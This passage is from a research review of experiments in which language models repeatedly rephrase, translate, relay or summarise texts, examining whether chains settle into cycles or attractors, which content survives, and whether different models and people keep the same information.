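| Perez and colleagues | Rephrase, take inspiration or continue | Six, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 | 20 texts, 5 runs of each, 50 steps | 0.8 | Toxicity, positivity, difficulty, length |
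| *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* | Paraphrase | Eight, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 1,400 sentences and 300 paragraphs, 15 steps | 0.6 | Edit distance |
| Geng and colleagues | Rephrase; translate and back | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 450 sentences, 50 steps (500 in one test) | Greedy and 0.7 | Number of distinct sentences; similarity scores |
| *The PIMMUR Principles* | Relay | GPT-3.5 | 20 texts, 5 runs of each, 15 steps | As in the experiment it repeats | Similarity of meaning |
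| Kong and colleagues | Free conversation | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | No source text; 3 runs of 1,000 rounds per model | 0 to 2 in one test | Vocabulary; similarity of meaning |

Some of these tasks are further from summarising than others. In their main prompt, Geng and colleagues asked the model to keep all the original meaning and explicitly forbade a summary. In their rephrasing prompt, Perez and colleagues also asked the model to keep the meaning, and they set no length. Relaying a message is closer to summarising, because people who pass on a story usually leave things out, but nothing forced the models to do so. We therefore can't learn from any of these chains what a model drops when it has too little space to keep everything.

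Most of the experiments also used old models, released in 2024 or earlier, so their results describe how that generation behaved. The exceptions are the conversations, which included two models from 2026, and one small test with DeepSeek V4.

### When a single chain stops changing

Chains of rewrites settle quickly when the model always picks the most likely token. In one example, Geng and colleagues started with the sentence "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5-7B kept changing "begin" to "start" and back. Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one.

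Exact repetition is much less reliable with sampling. The same researchers ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps at a temperature of 0.7 on 150 sentences from each of three collections.

| | Film scripts | Books and their summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of distinct versions after 50 steps | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Average number after 500 steps | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains with at most three versions in the last 50 steps | 7% | 11% | 5% |
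| Chains still producing new versions in the last 50 steps | 67% | 66% | 76% |

New versions became rarer over time, going from about one every two steps to about one every five or six for scripts and books. Most chains also kept returning to a core of about ten sentences, where they spent an estimated 60 to 75 per cent of their time. But the chains still hadn't reached their long-run behaviour. A long-run distribution fitted to the first half of a chain predicted the second half less well than the plain frequencies from the first half did.

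*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* reports much more regular behaviour, even with sampling. Its score is one minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two steps earlier. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, as a proportion of their length. A chain that alternates perfectly between two texts scores 1. On English sentences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. GPT-4o's texts two steps apart differed by about 19 per cent on average, compared with the paper's figure of 68 per cent for a direct paraphrase.

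However, the procedure tends to produce high scores. At every step, the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, so these chains were closer to greedy decoding than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would be. Choosing a candidate at random instead made the chains less periodic. A text that never changes also scores 1, so the score alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point, although the paper's step-by-step comparisons show alternation.

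The instruction to paraphrase probably explains why the cycles have two members. It forces the model to change something, and the model's next most likely wording is often the one it dropped a step earlier. When the prompt also included the previous paraphrase and asked for a text different from both, cycles of three appeared. An instruction to summarise doesn't require any change to a text that is already short enough, so summary chains should reach fixed points more often. The fixed points that Wu and colleagues found fit this explanation, since their prompt allowed the model to leave good sentences unchanged.

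The paper attributes the cycles to reversibility. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is usually true, so the model can easily return to the earlier sentence. Four other tasks that the paper treats as reversible also produced cycles, with scores from 0.87 for translation to 0.65 for making informal text formal. Formalising seems the least reversible of the four, so its having the lowest score supports the explanation.

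Summarising is not reversible while it is still removing detail. For example, the 56-word story of the flood at Brask would not be a sensible summary of the 30-word version. We shouldn't expect cycles of this kind until a summary chain has stopped shortening the text and is only rewording it.

### When different sources end up alike

Of the five experiments, only the one by Perez and colleagues systematically tests whether chains from different sources merge. They chose 20 scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments with a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They scored every chain on these properties at the start and after 50 steps, and fitted a straight line to predict the final score from the initial one.

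Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final positivity is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the initial positivity. A text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.1. If the same line holds for another 50 steps, the text reaches 0.34, then 0.44 after 50 more, and it approaches 0.5. In general, a line with intercept $I$ and slope $s$ leads towards

$$l = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

as long as $s$ is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues treat $l$ as the position of an attractor and $1-s$ as its strength, which is 0.6 here. If the slope is near zero, the final score hardly depends on the source.

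By this definition, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. The test is lenient because even a slope of 0.95 passes, and any error in scoring the original texts flattens the line. A straight line can also misrepresent where the texts end up. For both Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, so the calculated attractor may lie between them, where there are few texts.

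Toxicity had the strongest attractors, with scores falling quickly to a narrow range near zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. On a scale from 0 to 1, attraction was probably 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for continuing than for rephrasing.

These properties can converge even when the content does not. One source was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had mocked their service. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, most of the insults were gone, but the veteran still ended the friendship and still mentioned the missing apology and the remarks about Vietnam. After 50 continuations, the text had become a tribute to a dead friend, and the version that took inspiration from the message ended as general advice about "authentic" relationships. Neither had anything to do with the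 quarrel.

Specific content also survived when Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rephrase whole paragraphs. In one of the most frequently recurring sentences, Madame Defarge passes by with a nod, and in another, Cunegonde resists two men. A sentence about Sue, who has two children and is expecting a third, appeared 46 times in 50 steps. A reader could still identify some of the novels. These were the most persistent sentences from 150 paragraphs, so they overstate how stable a typical sentence is, but they are still hard to reconcile with quick merging.

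Kong and colleagues recorded conversations that had no source text, yet separate runs stayed fairly close to each other in meaning. Since the runs began with the same instructions, this can't show that summary chains from different sources would converge. It may show what a model tends to produce without outside constraints, which is roughly where we would expect a summary chain to end up once it retained nothing from its source. It doesn't show how long that would take.

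### When models reach the same result

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different models will keep the same content from the same source. None of the five experiments measures this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The most encouraging result is that the two-step cycles persisted in paraphrase chains that alternated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3-8B also predicted the other models' paraphrases increasingly well as the chain went on. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* interprets this as a "statistical optimum" that several models share.

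The second finding has a simpler explanation. The test measured how well Llama could predict each text from the one before it. Once a chain makes only small changes, each text is mostly a copy of the last, and any competent model can predict a copy. The models could have quite different preferences and still produce this result.

Other comparisons found differences between models. In the greedy chains about the prologue, Qwen kept "we" as the subject while Llama replaced it with "the story" or "the narrative", and each model then kept its own wording in later rewrites. Perez and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. Llama-3-8B's attractor for positivity was between 0.20 and 0.70 lower than GPT-4o-mini's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B alternated, the attractor usually, but not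 always, lay between those of the two models run separately.

All the models converged on low toxicity, probably because companies train them in similar ways. Perez and colleagues compared two models with their base versions, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The base versions already drifted towards low toxicity, perhaps because their developers had filtered the training data, and further training seemed to strengthen this drift. The convergence therefore doesn't show that polite language is a natural feature of the world, and agreement about content could also come from similar training.

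Comparing models after one step can also mislead. On the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but within nine steps Llama's had become much less toxic. Two models' first summaries of a novel may therefore poorly predict which model's chain would stay closer to what people keep.

### Temperature

A higher temperature makes the wording of a chain less repetitive, but it can also make the source lose influence faster. When Perez and colleagues raised the temperature for Llama-3-8B, attraction became stronger for rephrasing and for taking inspiration, but not for continuing. They suggest that randomness loosens the constraints on what a model can write, so each step changes the text more and the source loses influence in fewer steps. Continuing the text already moves it so far from the source that there may be little influence left to lose.

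In paraphrase chains with GPT-4o-mini, a higher temperature increased the differences between versions, but the two-step cycle remained until the output became nonsense. Kong and colleagues compared conversations at temperatures of 0 and 2. Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words at 2, but the distance in meaning between the start of a conversation and its later parts fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and that between separate runs from 0.45 to 0.02.

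These distances come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. At a temperature of 2, much of the text was probably gibberish, and an embedding model may well give all gibberish similar numbers. In that case, the figures don't show that the models kept returning to one idea.

Running a summary chain at a temperature of zero would make settling easy to detect, but it wouldn't show how much more likely the model was to produce the final text than other texts. At a temperature of 0.7, few chains might keep producing exactly the same text for long, so the experimenter would have to run several chains from each source and look for recurring content rather than identical text.

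### The instruction

The relay experiment is the clearest test of the instruction's effect. The original prompt told each model to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* compares this with a prompt that didn't mention accuracy and another that asked for as much inaccuracy as possible. The researchers ran 100 chains of GPT-3.5 with each prompt and measured how similar in meaning each message was to the starting message.

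The similarity fell significantly faster without the request for accuracy, so part of the stability in the original experiment came from that request. The reported coefficient is 0.011. If this is the extra loss per step, the gap after 15 steps would be about 0.16 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

The paper also found no significant difference between leaving accuracy out of the prompt and asking for inaccuracy, but a p-value of 0.079 doesn't show that there is no difference. It would be surprising if GPT-3.5 garbled a message as much by default as when told to. The paper treats the results from the prompt that doesn't mention accuracy as the model's own tendency, but a model given no stated aim still has to infer what the user wants.

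A related problem is that models may recognise an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that six recent models identified the purpose of published social simulations from their prompts in 65 per cent of cases. A model that recognises the telephone game might garble the message because players in that game are expected to. Repeated summarising is less prone to this problem because each step looks like an ordinary user request.

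The results also depend on how much freedom the instruction gives. Perez and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B for new texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attraction for every property except length. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar weakened the paraphrase cycles of GPT-4o-mini, reducing the score from 0.80 to 0.67.

However, Geng and colleagues found that a detailed request to preserve all the meaning produced about as many distinct sentences as a bare request to rephrase, whereas the choice between greedy decoding and sampling had a large effect. This is compatible with the relay experiment, which measured something different. An instruction could make a model more faithful without changing how many ways it phrases the same content.

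Whether the text already fits the length limit may matter as much as the instruction's wording. "Summarise this in at most 30 words" gives a model a great deal of freedom with a novel but almost none with a 20-word text. The findings on freedom suggest that the model's own tendencies would have most influence in the early steps, when it has to choose what to keep.

### Length

None of the rewriting experiments varies a word limit, so the effect of a tighter one is untested. In the conversations, Kong and colleagues compared limits of 200 and 1,500 tokens per contribution. No change to the settings, including this one, reliably broadened the range of meaning. But limiting how much a model may add to a conversation is very different from forcing it to cut a text.

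Longer sources make exact repetition less likely. Among sentences from the book collection, longer ones had more distinct versions under sampling, with a correlation of 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini. For film scripts the correlation was only 0.23. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred verbatim in 50 steps, even though individual sentences often did. This could be largely because a paragraph recurs only if all its sentences do. If each of eight sentences independently has an 80 per cent chance of recurring, the whole paragraph has only a 17 per cent chance. A four-word summary that stays fixed may therefore be no more stable per word than a paragraph that keeps changing.

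Without a word limit, texts can also grow. In a sampled chain, Llama-3.1-8B turned the five-word sentence "We begin with a prologue" into a 36-word sentence after 50 steps. The model added that the prologue offered background information, established the setting and prepared the reader for later events. These details might be expected of any prologue, but none were in the source. A word limit would have prevented most of these additions, though the model could still have used them to replace something in the source.

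### Stable wording and stable meaning

The growing prologue also drifted slowly. Neighbouring versions were often similar, so someone who compared each text only with the previous one could have missed how far the chain had moved. Small losses also accumulate. If each step preserves a particular fact 99 per cent of the time, the fact survives 50 steps only about 61 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues therefore define similarity scores against both the previous text and the source.

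Meaning can also change just before the wording settles. In one translation chain, GPT-4o-mini started with a present-tense sentence in which Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter "with a mixture of emotions". The first trip into French and back changed the sentence to the past tense, and the next nine trips returned that past-tense version word for word. Anyone who started measuring after the first trip would have missed the change.

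Wording also commonly keeps changing while the meaning stays nearly the same. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 163 versions of a news sentence, many of them probably trivial rewordings. In the models' conversations, vocabulary kept growing for 1,000 rounds while the meaning moved little. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.192, on a measure where zero means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The distance was about 0.14 greater for people discussing matched topics on Reddit, but they could also bring in news and personal experience, while the models had only their own conversation.

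Kong and colleagues call this narrowing "semantic collapse". In a summary chain, the same low figure would mean that the late summaries had stayed close to the source. A low distance between chains from different sources, however, would suggest that the summaries had lost what distinguished those sources. An experimenter needs both figures to tell faithful summaries from generic ones.

Embedding distances need checking against the texts themselves. When Kong and colleagues trained models to be more varied, the distance between separate runs increased, but only because each run had degenerated into a different kind of repetitive nonsense. Edit distance, in contrast, can understate a difference, since it counts changes of wording without regard to their importance. Changing "the mayor had closed the bridge" to "the mayor had not closed the bridge" adds one word but reverses the fact that explains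 why nobody was on the bridge when it fell.

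## Which content survives, and whether a reader can use it

A change in wording matters only if it changes what a reader can work out from the text. Even if a model returns the same summary of the flood at Brask for a hundred steps, the summary won't help someone who needs to know when the new bridge will open unless it mentions the three years.

### Sufficient summaries and stable summaries

Statisticians call a summary sufficient for a question if the full source would add nothing to the answer of someone who already has the summary. If $X$ is the source, $T$ the summary and $Q$ the answer, this means

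$$I(Q; X \mid T) = 0$$

"Flood destroys a bridge" is sufficient to answer whether the bridge is still standing, but not where the forty families slept. The fixed-point condition, $S(T) = T$, doesn't depend on the source or on any question, so a summary can be stable but useless, or remain sufficient while its wording changes at every step.

An experimenter can measure how useful a summary is by testing readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people answer three questions out of ten correctly with no text, nine with the source and five with the summary. The source adds six correct answers and the summary adds two, so the summary provides a third of the benefit. This test suits abstractions because they are meant to support predictions.

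The test doesn't show why particular content survived. It may have survived because many parts of the source supported it, because readers needed it, or because the model predicted it for any text of that kind. The first explanation, redundancy, bears most directly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, but in a news story the most redundant fact is often also the most useful and the most predictable.

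### What remained of a news story

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented 195-word article through chains of 100 steps, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash for every step. The article described a city's plan to renovate three libraries. At each step, they told the model to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent, with no word limit. This task is closer to summarising than those in most telephone-game experiments, because the model has to choose what to pass on.

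The researchers tracked 26 names, numbers, quotations and other details over 100 runs. On average, 8.8 survived to the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and then the count levelled off. The text shrank to about 50 words.

The count alone is unimpressive, because the first 50 words of the article contain nine of the 26 details, and a program that kept only those words would do as well. But the model didn't just keep the opening, since it usually dropped the project's two-year duration, which is in the first sentence, and often kept a survey result from the fourth paragraph.

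The city's name, Riverside, survived in every chain, the City Council in half and the vote count in 30 per cent. Quotations and hedges, such as the warning that the budget was "likely to increase", mostly disappeared within three steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain keeps a story's main reference points and loses the evidence and qualifications. Some of this gap may come from how survival was counted, since a hedge can be reworded and still survive more easily than a name can.

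They also gave about 200 people either the original article or a version that had been through the chain and a final step addressed to a human reader. The original's readers answered 81 per cent of four factual questions correctly, and the others answered 42 per cent. (One table in the paper implies 87 per cent for the original, apparently a misprint.)

| Question | Correct answers after the chain |
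|---|---|
| Share of residents in support | 88% |
| Cost of the project | 78% |
| Number of new jobs | 2% |
| Name of the councillor who objected | 1% |

These answers don't match how well the researchers' categories of detail survived. Most readers knew the share of residents in support, even though percentages were among the details that disappeared fastest. Quantities were among the most durable, but almost nobody knew the number of jobs. A detail's role in the story seems to matter more than its type.

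Riverside always survived even though the article names the city only once, so repetition doesn't explain it. The name may have survived because it comes near the start, because nearly every local news story names a city, or because readers need it to know which libraries the story is about. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers used one article and didn't vary where the name appeared or how often.

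### Certainty, viewpoints and feelings

The same instruction changed other kinds of content. In the table, readers' ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7, and a separate language model scored the texts for certainty and emotion.

| Source text | Change after 100 steps | Readers' ratings, original and transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten texts on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to very assertive | Gap between the most and least certain fell from 4.81 to 0.60 on a ten-point scale | Credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one |
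| Three views on data privacy | Average number of views present fell from 3 to 0.91 | Fair presentation of several views fell from 5.90 to 4.85 |
| Four arguments about a campus speaker | The two stronger arguments kept 13 percentage points more of their key phrases than the two weaker ones | Fairness to both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 |
| Posts about a new job, from flat to ecstatic | Intensity of the most emotional post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale | Genuineness of an intense post fell from 6.02 to 4.74 |

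All ten sweetener texts moved towards moderate confidence, so a reader of a late version could barely tell how sure the original writer had been. This fits the idea that chains drift towards what the model would write anyway. Yet readers found the level of confidence more appropriate after transmission, for both the tentative and the assertive text, so their trust is a poor guide to whether a summary is sufficient.

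In the privacy experiment, many texts changed from reports of what different people thought into frameworks with a fixed number of considerations. On a scale from 1 (viewpoints only) to 5 (framework only), the average score rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.88, and the largest possible with that average is 1.98. Most chains must therefore have ended near one extreme or the other, with few near the average, even though they all had the same source and instruction.

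Arguments in the campus experiment counted as strong if they came readily to mind and seemed relevant to the decision. Their survival could therefore show that the model keeps useful content or that it keeps predictable content. Survival also depended on what else was in the text. An argument about the university's reputation kept 38 per cent of its key phrases when it was the only argument and 15 per cent alongside three others, while the free speech argument's share rose from 18 to 27 per cent. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition mainly harms weak arguments, but across the eight arguments they tested on two issues, the difference between strong and weak was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$).

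The emotional posts give the clearest evidence that stability depends on the instruction as well as the model. In one version of the experiment, the judging model still classified 96 per cent of anxious posts as anxious after 100 steps. The researchers then asked for a version to share with a human reader, and the figure fell to 27 per cent in that single step. The exact figures are less reliable, because the judge had to choose one of five emotions, with no neutral option, and may have classified bland posts about a new job as hopeful.

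Readers' support for the library project and for hosting the speaker didn't differ significantly between the original and transmitted texts. But readers may have kept the views they already had, and no group gave an opinion without reading anything, which would have tested this. The result therefore doesn't show that the late texts were sufficient for those decisions.

### Trying to measure lost information

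Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, define compound information loss as one minus the mutual information between the source $S_0$ and the text after $n$ steps:

$$L_n = 1 - I(S_0; S_n)$$

This works only if we rescale the mutual information so that a perfect copy scores 1, which we can do by dividing it by the entropy of the source. Without rescaling, a perfect copy of the message naming a colour and a shape, which carried two bits, would have a "loss" of −1. To estimate the rescaled value, we would still have to run chains from many sources and try to match the final texts to them.

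Acharjee and colleagues do not make this estimate. They calculate three other scores, and a program that always returned "Something happened" could do well on all of them.

| Score (lower is better) | What it measures | Result for "Something happened" |
|---|---|---|
| Information Degradation Rate | Difference in meaning between neighbouring texts | Zero at every step after the first |
| Meaning Preservation Entropy | Uncertainty about whether each fact survives | Zero if every fact has certainly gone |
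| Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index | How far each text goes beyond what the source implies | Near zero, because the source implies it |

Stability and caution therefore raise the scores, as does retained information. This is unfortunate because the experiment itself is very close to the constant version of the proposed test. It has about 700 chains of summaries, drawn from more than 200 paragraphs of news, law, medicine and science. In the full-length chains, people or models write five successive summaries of 50 to 60 words, each based only on the previous one.

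Models appeared to preserve meaning better than people. On an automatic test of whether the source implied the final summary, human chains averaged 0.46 and five AI systems scored between 0.66 and 0.82. The highest-scoring system, Compound Beta, also had the least word overlap with the source. It may have paraphrased well, or it may have produced vague summaries that were easy for the source to imply. The paper concludes that chains of models drift most, although its results show the most drift in human chains. None of the scores shows which facts survived, so we can't tell from them whether those facts were redundant, useful or expected.

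A more direct method is to check individual claims. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts of 100 to 200 words into other languages and back, up to 100 times. They split each English version into short claims and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether the original supported each one.

In chains that went through several languages and models, the score had fallen to between 5 and 8 per cent by round 10 and to 4 per cent by round 100. It barely changed over those last ninety rounds, although almost everything in the texts was wrong. With randomness close to zero, a chain between English and French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady. Both kinds of chain levelled off, so a reader would have to compare the texts with the source to tell which were accurate.

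In one chain that went through Thai, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By round 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. A count of surviving details would include 50,000, although it was no longer the car's value and nobody was fined. Many reports of road accidents include a damaged car and some money, which suggests that expectation explains what survived better than redundancy does. But this is a single example, chosen to illustrate distortion.

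Checking claims also has a blind spot. It finds false statements but doesn't penalise omissions, so "Something happened" would again score perfectly.

### Tasks with known rules

Liu's text games avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the rules before anyone writes about them. The 56 games have 323 rules in total. To grade a note, a separate model reads it and answers a multiple-choice question about each rule. Each question includes an option for rules the note doesn't mention, so omissions count against the note as well as false statements. Two such models agreed on 91 per cent of answers.

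The games also provide both of the baselines that a test of sufficiency needs. Across all the games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.96 out of 5 with no note and 4.96 with a designer's note that stated every rule. With the notes from the later part of a chain, it scored 3.77. The inherited notes thus provided

$$\frac{3.77 - 1.96}{4.96 - 1.96} \approx 60\%$$

of the benefit of knowing all the rules. The same calculation gives 69 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 30 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

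Sol's notes had 30 per cent of the rules right after the first game and 50 per cent by the fifth, where the figure stayed. An experimenter who checked only for stability would not have noticed that the notes still lacked half of what a reader needed.

The comparison with writers who could read the full record shows how much is lost by writing each note from the previous one. Liu also gave some players the record instead of a note, which separates the loss due to a single compression from the loss due to changing players. The table gives each loss in marks out of 5, for the ten games where each model lost most.

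| Cause of the loss | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes from earlier notes | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Compressing the record once | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Changing the player | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |

Sol and Astra lose more through the chain of summaries than through the message. Terra loses slightly more when it compresses the record once, so a poor final text from a weaker model may mostly reflect poor summarising. As before, the choice of games probably exaggerates the result in the first row.

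Later players mainly received the rules that a single game could reveal. Using a chain lowered the score by only 0.03 marks in the 13 games that Sol could win within two attempts with full memory, but by 1.01 marks in the 23 games that it won only after more than four attempts or never won.

This resembles Wentworth's redundancy condition. A rule that can be learned from any single attempt is redundant across attempts, so each new writer can rediscover it. The chain tends to lose rules that a player can work out only by combining several attempts. This result partly follows from the design, since each writer sees only one attempt and the previous note. It is still better evidence for redundancy than the news story, because the games use made-up names that give a model fewer expectations to rely on.

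Usefulness doesn't explain what the notes contained. In the ten games where Sol lost most, only 16 per cent of the text in its late notes stated true general rules, while 65 per cent described events from a single game. Those events were of little use to the next player, who started from a different layout. Whether a rule concerned a goal, a danger or a quantity also made little difference to how often Sol included it. Sol rarely included any of these kinds of rule in its notes on the games about machines, and included all of them more often in other games.

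### Whether the reader can use the summary

A summary can contain everything a reader needs, and the reader may still be unable to use it. Several of the designer's notes stated every rule of a game, but the model that tested them couldn't win reliably until Liu's team reworded the notes. The definition of sufficiency doesn't cover this problem because it assumes a reader who can extract any information that is present.

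A small experiment with invented languages shows the effect of both the reader and the task. Claude Opus 4.8 studied 100 translated phrases from each of 48 languages and summarised each grammar in at most 150 tokens. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then translated new phrases, with a glossary for vocabulary.

| What Gemma received, besides the glossary | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
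| The summary | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

The summary was about as useful to Gemma as the examples, but adding the examples to the summary still helped. Gemma also did better with the summary than with the full rulebook used to generate the language, apparently because Opus had phrased the rules more clearly.

Qwen2.5-7B, an even weaker reader, translated no better with the summary than with the glossary alone. But with the summary, its accuracy at judging whether a translation was correct rose from 51 to 64 per cent. If the experimenters had tested only translation, they would have concluded that the summary contained nothing useful to Qwen.

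The experiment involved only one round of summarising, so it doesn't show how much of this benefit would survive repeated summarising. It also can't separate redundancy from usefulness, because a grammar rule that appears in many examples is usually one a translator often needs.

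## Do people and different models keep the same things?

A detail that survives one model's chain of summaries may be particular to that model. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that other models and people would keep it too. Psychologists ran such chains with people long before language models existed, and at least one study has run similar chains with both people and a model. Most evidence on agreement between models comes from comparing their internal representations rather than their summaries.

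### Chains of people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett proposed serial reproduction in 1932 to study how past experience affects the way people perceive something new. It is a version of the telephone game in which each person reproduces a story or picture from memory for the next.

In 2010, Xu and Griffiths modelled each person in a chain as combining a noisy view of the stimulus with expectations about what such things are usually like. If everyone has the same expectations, the chain converges to them, just as a chain of iterated learners converges to the learners' shared prior.

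Suppose people redraw a line from memory. They expect lines to be about 10 cm long, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and each drawing misses the length its maker had in mind by a random error of about 1 cm. A person who sees a line should then give it a weight of 0.8 and the expected length a weight of 0.2. Starting from a 20 cm line, the average length after $n$ people is

$$10 + 10 \times 0.8^n$$

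centimetres, which is 18 cm after one person and 11.1 cm after ten. If the error is 2 cm, the weights are equal and the average is within a hundredth of a centimetre of 10 after ten people. An experimenter can therefore measure expectations that the people in the chain might not be able to describe.

### People and GPT-4 in similar chains

*Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* extends this method to chains that pass through language. The stimuli were seven-by-seven grids of red and white squares, with about 560 trillion possible grids. In the image-only chains, each person looked at a grid for five seconds and then reproduced it from memory. In the mixed chains, one person described a grid in words and the next drew a grid from the description.

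The researchers recruited 348 native English speakers and ran 100 chains of each kind, with ten grids per chain. Both kinds started from the same random grids. GPT-4 also completed 100 chains of each kind.

If people have the same expectations about grids whether they see them or read about them, adding language shouldn't change which grids the chain produces in the long run. A difference between an image-only chain and a mixed chain, which also uses descriptions, is therefore a sign that those expectations differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people expect a checkerboard 30 per cent of the time when they look at a grid and 70 per cent of the time when they read a description, and that each grid or description points to the right pattern 90 per cent of the time. In the image-only chain, people eventually infer a checkerboard 30 per cent of the time. In the mixed chain, the people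 who draw from descriptions infer one 55 per cent of the time.

The study used three measures of a grid's complexity: the estimated length of the shortest program that could produce it, the balance of red and white squares, and how hard it is to predict a square from its neighbours. No single measure would have been enough. For example, a checkerboard scores near the maximum for balance because it has almost equal numbers of red and white squares, but it takes only one word to describe.

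Passing the grids through language made them simpler on all three measures, and the effect was larger for people than for GPT-4. The difference was only just significant for program length ($p = 0.044$) and clearer for the other two measures. People's most common grids in the mixed chains were patterns with easy names, such as checkerboards, squares and stripes, while those in their image-only chains were harder to describe. GPT-4's most common grids were easy to describe in both kinds of chain.

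The researchers also tried to predict each grid's complexity from a numerical encoding of its description, which worked better for GPT-4's grids than for people's. They conclude that GPT-4 relied on something close to language even when the task was purely visual, while people's visual and verbal expectations were further apart.

Differences between the tasks make this conclusion less secure. People had to remember the grid, but GPT-4 could see the image while printing it as a matrix of ones and zeros, as accurately as possible. A model that read images perfectly would have copied every grid unchanged. GPT-4's grids changed more from step to step than people's did, so many of the changes were probably misreadings. The matrix was also text, so GPT-4's "image-only" chains already passed through symbols, which may be why adding a description made less difference.

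GPT-4's grids were more complex than people's on average, and the gap was wider in the mixed chains because language simplified people's grids more than GPT-4's.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and no known study has repeated the experiment with a newer model, so the result is too old to show what current models can do. The finding about people still matters for the proposed test because a summary chain begins and ends in words. Even if people and models kept the same content in such a chain, people might have other concepts that they use when looking at things but rarely put into words.

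### How similar are models' internal representations?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Two networks may use completely different numbers and still represent the same inputs as similar. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

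Their main measure uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, it compares the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to it with the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that match, so identical arrangements score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. But the highest agreement between vision and language was only 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours out of ten. The paper leaves open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

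It also gives an argument for why agreement should occur. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together in time. Under ideal conditions, the similarity that such a network assigns to two observations $a$ and $b$ is

$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose pictures of floods occur near pictures of sandbags four times as often as they would by chance. With logarithms to base 2, their similarity is $2 + c$. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, sentences about floods and sandbags would occur together equally often. A network that learned only from sentences would therefore assign the same similarities as one that learned only from pictures.

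Pictures and sentences don't match one to one. A photograph of Brask under water has many possible captions, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They expect agreement to be limited by how much information pictures and text share.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of shared structure in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They translated one model's representations of texts into another's without showing the translator the same text in both forms. This is a little like matching two unlabelled maps of the same towns. If the distances between towns form an irregular pattern, you can tell which dot is which from the pattern alone.

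The translator learned from a million short passages encoded by one model and a different million encoded by the other. A second network was trained to distinguish translated representations from real ones, and the translator was trained to make that harder. The translator also had to preserve the similarities between texts, and translating a representation there and back had to recover the original. For one pair of models, removing any one of several of these components reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

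The table shows how often the correct text's representation was the closest match to the translation. The first three rows cover pairs of models built on different underlying networks. In the last two rows, one model was CLIP, which was trained on both text and images.

| Texts | Number of candidates | Correct match came first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 82–100% |
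| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia-based texts, translated into CLIP's format | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Wikipedia-based texts, translated from CLIP's format | 8,192 | 0–72% |

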